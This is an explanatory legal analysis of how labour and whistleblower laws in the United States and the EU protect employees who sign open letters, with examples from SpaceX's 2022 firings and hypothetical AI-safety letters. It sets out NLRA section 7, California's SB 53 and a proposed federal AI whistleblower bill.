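Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act is the only part of United States law that protects people because they act together, and SpaceX's right to dismiss the people behind its staff letter depended on it at first. Section 7 covers even public letters, but only if they concern employees' own working conditions. Whistleblower laws protect each person for what they report, regardless of how many others report it too. These laws cover reports of dangers and lawbreaking, but usually only when made to an official recipient. A public letter about a danger to the public can therefore fall outside both kinds of protection.

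### What section 7 protects

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees, with or without a union, the right to engage in "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", as well as the right to form unions. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The act doesn't apply to the federal government as an employer, so the agency staff who signed letters in 2025 could not rely on it.

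An employee who thinks a company has broken the act has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). The agency's general counsel decides whether to prosecute, and the employee can't sue under the act instead. If the employee wins, the board can order the company to give back the job and make up the lost pay.

The board's test for concerted activity comes from two *Meyers Industries* decisions in the 1980s. Employees act in concert when they act with colleagues or on their colleagues' authority, and not solely for themselves. One person can also meet the test by trying to start group action or by taking a shared complaint to management. The law may therefore protect an organiser who asks colleagues to sign a letter about their pay, even before anyone has agreed, but it does not protect an engineer who complains only about his own bonus.

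The activity must also aim to improve employees' working conditions or their position as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this can include appeals to lawmakers and the public, but that activity too weakly linked to employees' interests is not protected. Law360's *Non-Work Political Advocacy Not Shielded By Labor Law* describes a worker whom the NLRB protected for supporting environmental safety laws before Congress, because the laws affected workers who handled toxic materials. NLRB lawyers found no such link in the case of a Maryland state delegate who testified to a county council about police reform, so the testimony was not protected.

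Section 2 of the act excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is anyone with authority to do any of twelve things, such as hiring, disciplining or assigning work to other employees, if doing so requires independent judgement. A senior researcher who decides what colleagues work on may be a supervisor whatever her title. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who set company policy. Section 7 therefore doesn't protect many of the senior people whose names give a letter weight.

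Employees can lose protection because of what they write. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court held that a television station could fire technicians for disloyalty after they handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes without mentioning their contract dispute. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), a federal appeals court reached the same result for sandwich-shop workers who wanted paid sick leave and made posters warning customers that ill staff might have made their food. The posters did mention the dispute, but the court found this attack on the product too disloyal to be protected.

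Confidential material can have the same effect. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* (2026) describes an employee who posted about working conditions on social media and included a password-protected link to an internal meeting about sensitive business matters. NLRB lawyers concluded that the link removed protection from the whole post, partly because the employee could have reached colleagues without it. Their advice does not bind the board, but it indicates which cases the agency will prosecute.

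An employer may also give a reason other than the letter, as OpenAI did when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The general counsel then has to show that the employee engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew, and that the activity helped motivate the punishment. The employer can still win by proving it would have punished the employee anyway. In September 2026 the board returned to this test for employees accused of abusive conduct during protected activity, according to Mondaq's *Back To Wright Line* (2026). Signers who insult an executive in an otherwise protected letter are therefore easier to punish than they were under the previous rule.

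### Two letters from the same staff

Suppose fifty engineers publish a letter asking their company to stop punishing staff who criticise it and to drop exit agreements that ban criticism, like those OpenAI used until 2024. Discipline and severance terms are working conditions, so section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act probably protects every signer who is not a supervisor. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that a company breaks the act merely by offering employees a severance agreement with a broad ban on criticism.

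That ruling may not last. President Trump's appointees now hold a majority on the board, and National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026) predicts that it will reverse more decisions from the Biden years. In December 2025, the agency dropped a case accusing SpaceX of using illegally coercive terms, including confidentiality rules, in its severance and arbitration agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026).

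Suppose the same fifty engineers write that the company's next model could help someone make a biological weapon, and ask the company to delay the release. Section 7 probably doesn't cover them, because they are trying to protect the public. The board drew a similar line in *Five Star Transportation* (2007), where school-bus drivers had written separate letters to a school committee. It protected the drivers who had written mainly about their pay and conditions, but not those who had written mainly about the safety of the service.

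In July 2026, NLRB lawyers read section 7 strictly and concluded that it did not protect a protest on Microsoft's campus for which the company had fired two employees (NLRB, *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)*, 2026). The protesters wanted Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli government. The lawyers wrote that section 7 does not cover attempts to influence a company's product or managerial policies, even if the results might affect the company's finances and so its employees' pay. The protest invitation had linked indirectly to a months-old petition with one demand about employees' safety and freedom to speak, but the lawyers thought this connection was too weak.

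This advice is not binding either. Decker (2026) points out in *September 4, 2026* that the advice departs from the board's 2024 decision protecting a Home Depot worker's Black Lives Matter display. Hugh Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, said a board under a different administration could reach a different conclusion.

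The fifty engineers could improve their position by adding a demand about their own work to the letter, such as a right to refuse to work on the model, but they couldn't count on this to protect them. The NLRB lawyers cited a 2012 court decision that employees can't gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one". By the same reasoning, *Pacing the Frontier* probably had little protection under section 7, because its signers asked a government to prepare for slowing AI development. Such a request concerns public policy rather than working conditions, however many people sign it.

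### The SpaceX letter

The SpaceX engineers had a stronger claim, because their complaint was partly about their workplace. They circulated their open letter in June 2022, a few weeks after Business Insider reported that the company had settled a flight attendant's claim of sexual misconduct against its chief executive, Elon Musk. Musk denied the allegation. In the letter, the engineers called his behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment", as International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reports. They asked SpaceX to distance itself from his social media posts and enforce its policy against harassment.

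The next day SpaceX fired four people it had identified as authors. It cited their part in "conceiving, writing, and distributing" the letter, according to Santiago (2026), in *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*. Its human resources department then investigated others suspected of helping, and SpaceX fired four more who admitted that they had. The company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff the letter had made employees feel "uncomfortable, intimidated and bullied". SpaceX maintained that it had fired the eight for breaking company policies.

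The eight engineers filed separate charges with the NLRB on 16 November 2022. The agency's investigators found merit in the charges, and on 3 January 2024 it combined them in a single complaint, but it had not yet ruled on them. SpaceX sued the agency the next day, arguing that its structure was unconstitutional, partly because the president could not freely remove its board members and judges. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the hearing on hold. *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*, by Proskauer, a law firm that represents employers, reports that in August 2025 the court upheld orders blocking the case because it thought SpaceX's argument about removal would probably succeed. The NLRB chose not to challenge the decision. A union asked to appeal in its place, but the Supreme Court refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Court Nixes Union’s Bid to Appeal Ruling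 in NLRB’s Place* (2025).

SpaceX's other argument, which ended the case, was that it was a transport company under the Railway Labor Act. That law governs railways and airlines and lacks an equivalent of section 7's broad protection for collective action. The NLRB's general counsel under President Biden rejected this argument. After Trump fired her, the agency asked for an opinion from the National Mediation Board, which oversees labour relations in those industries.

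The engineers objected that Congress had never extended the railway law to space travel, and that SpaceX flew only customers it had chosen. In *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), the National Mediation Board sided with the company. It reasoned that rockets pass through the same airspace as airliners on their way to space, and that SpaceX advertises its launches to anyone willing to pay. It also noted that it had treated helicopter companies as air carriers since 1957, although Congress had probably not had them in mind.

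The NLRB dismissed the charges on 9 February 2026. *NLRB General Counsel Affirms Dismissal Of SpaceX Suit* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the general counsel's office rejected the engineers' challenge on 14 May. In June the Fifth Circuit dismissed SpaceX's remaining appeal against the agency (Mealey's, *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision*, 2026). After three and a half years of proceedings, nobody had ruled on whether section 7 protected the letter.

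The mediation board's opinion may also affect AI researchers, because SpaceX has since bought the AI developer xAI, as Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action* noted. If the railway law covers everyone who works for SpaceX, the people who build its AI models have also lost the protection of section 7. They could argue that the law doesn't cover them, based on a 1963 court ruling that the mediation board mentions. The court held that the railway law didn't apply to Pan American employees who maintained a nuclear research station, because their work had nothing to do with transport.

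The eight engineers still have a lawsuit under California law. In June 2024 they accused SpaceX and Musk of retaliation and wrongful termination. They also accused the company of sexual harassment and discrimination. All eight had signed contracts requiring them to take disputes to private arbitration. A federal law exempts sexual harassment disputes from such contracts, and on 10 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, ruled by two to one that the exemption covered the whole case. It held that the engineers only had to assert that the conduct was sexual harassment. The dissenting judge warned that any employee could now escape arbitration by using "the magic words". The case returns to a trial judge, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

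The surviving claims are based on rights each engineer would have had alone. The exemption from arbitration would not help someone fired over a letter about AI safety, so a signer with a similar contract would probably have to argue the case in private arbitration.

### Laws that protect the person who reports

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law written for AI whistleblowers. It added Section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code, forbidding developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who meets certain conditions.

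- Her job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.
- She must give it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

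The law has no separate rule for groups, so each co-signer has to meet all three conditions. If forty people write to the attorney general and three of them assess safety risks, only those three can rely on section 1107.1. If the forty publish their letter instead, the law protects none of them, because the public is not on its list of recipients.

Reasonable cause also depends on what each signer knows. An engineer who ran a failed test has a better basis for belief than a colleague who signed after only hearing about it. The law does not require first-hand knowledge, but it does not specify whether a trusted colleague's word is enough. A co-signer would be safer if she read the results before signing, provided her job allows her to see them.

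The thirty-seven other signers may be able to use section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers employees of any kind who report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 makes that section more useful because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a published safety promise can now be a violation of law.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they worked on safety. They could report lawbreaking, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Each person would still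 need to reasonably believe the problem existed and to report it to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or someone suitable inside the company. An employer could not use an arbitration agreement to keep the case out of court.

The European Union's whistleblower directive (2019/1937) can protect people who sign an open letter. Under Article 15, they may go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. They may also go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation. Article 6 requires each person to have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. It also protects people who report anonymously if someone later identifies them.

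The directive does more for a group than the American laws in one respect. Article 4 also protects people who confidentially help someone report, and colleagues who could suffer retaliation because of their connection with that person. It could therefore protect a colleague who helps with a draft but never signs. However, the directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act adds breaches of that act. The directive works through each member state's legislation, so it would rarely help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

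Some agencies accept joint complaints and pay for them, though SB 53 offers no such award. Section 21F of the US Securities Exchange Act defines a whistleblower as one person, or two or more "acting jointly", who report a breach of securities law. If their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. That range applies to all the whistleblowers together, and the commission decides how to divide an award between people who report separately. If it collected $10 million, five people would share between $1 million and $3 million.

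### Five signers of one letter

Suppose five people connected with a Californian AI company sign a letter to its chief executive and the state attorney general. They object to a company rule against criticising its products. They also report that the company released a model despite signs that it could help someone make a biological weapon. For the table, suppose also that all five have good grounds for what they report and that the manager runs a sales team.

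| Signer | Section 7, for objecting to the rule | SB 53, for reporting the danger | Federal bill, if it became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes, unless she supervises others | Yes | Yes |
| Manager | No | No | Yes |
| Independent contractor | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Former employee | Possibly | Doubtful | Yes |
| Engineer on a work visa | Yes, unless he supervises others | Only if his job includes managing safety risks | Yes |

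The company could fire the manager for objecting to the rule without breaking section 7, even though it could not fire the researcher for signing the same sentence. The manager would have better protection under SB 53 if she ran the safety team. The contractor's position depends on whether she really works for herself. If a staffing agency employs her, she may have rights under section 7, although the agency and the company might dispute which of them was responsible. The company could still refuse to let the former employee sell his shares.

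The engineer on a visa has the same rights as a citizen in the same job, but much less time to use them. If he holds an H-1B visa, as many foreign engineers in the United States do, he usually has at most sixty days after losing his job to find another sponsor, change his immigration status or leave the country. The SpaceX engineers have been waiting more than four years for a ruling on their dismissals, so a court victory would come much too late to keep him in the country.

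If the five worked in the European Union and reported a breach that the directive covers, all of them could qualify for protection. The directive applies to managers, contractors and former workers as well as current staff.

### Shared lawyers and shared mistakes

People who favour signing together can reply that a legal right is worth little to someone who can't afford to enforce it. If a lawsuit costs $400,000, eight plaintiffs could pay $50,000 each, or five hundred sympathetic signers could pay $800 each. Lawyers may also be more willing to take a case without upfront payment when several clients could win damages.

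A group can also supply evidence that a lone employee would struggle to get. Under SB 53, a dismissed employee first has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. Her co-signers can testify about whether the manager mentioned the letter, or whether the company tolerated the same alleged misconduct from people who had not signed. If she shows this, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Section 8(a)(4) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to punish employees who file charges with the labour board or testify in its cases.

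However, one signer's mistake can give the employer an argument against everyone. Suppose one of five signers adds a link to a confidential test report. If the link is in the text they all signed, the company can cite the NLRB lawyers' advice about the password-protected link against all five. If she sent the link to a reporter on her own, the other four have a good defence, but they may have to show that they did not know, and the company may read all their work messages to check. The five could then not safely share a lawyer, because the best defence for four of them would be to blame the fifth.

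Circulating a draft to possible co-signers can create a legal risk if it contains trade secrets. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the United States Code, a person may give a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. That protection does not cover showing the secret to possible co-signers. An engineer who could lawfully send a failed test's technical details to the attorney general might therefore break the law by sending the same details to forty former colleagues for their signatures.
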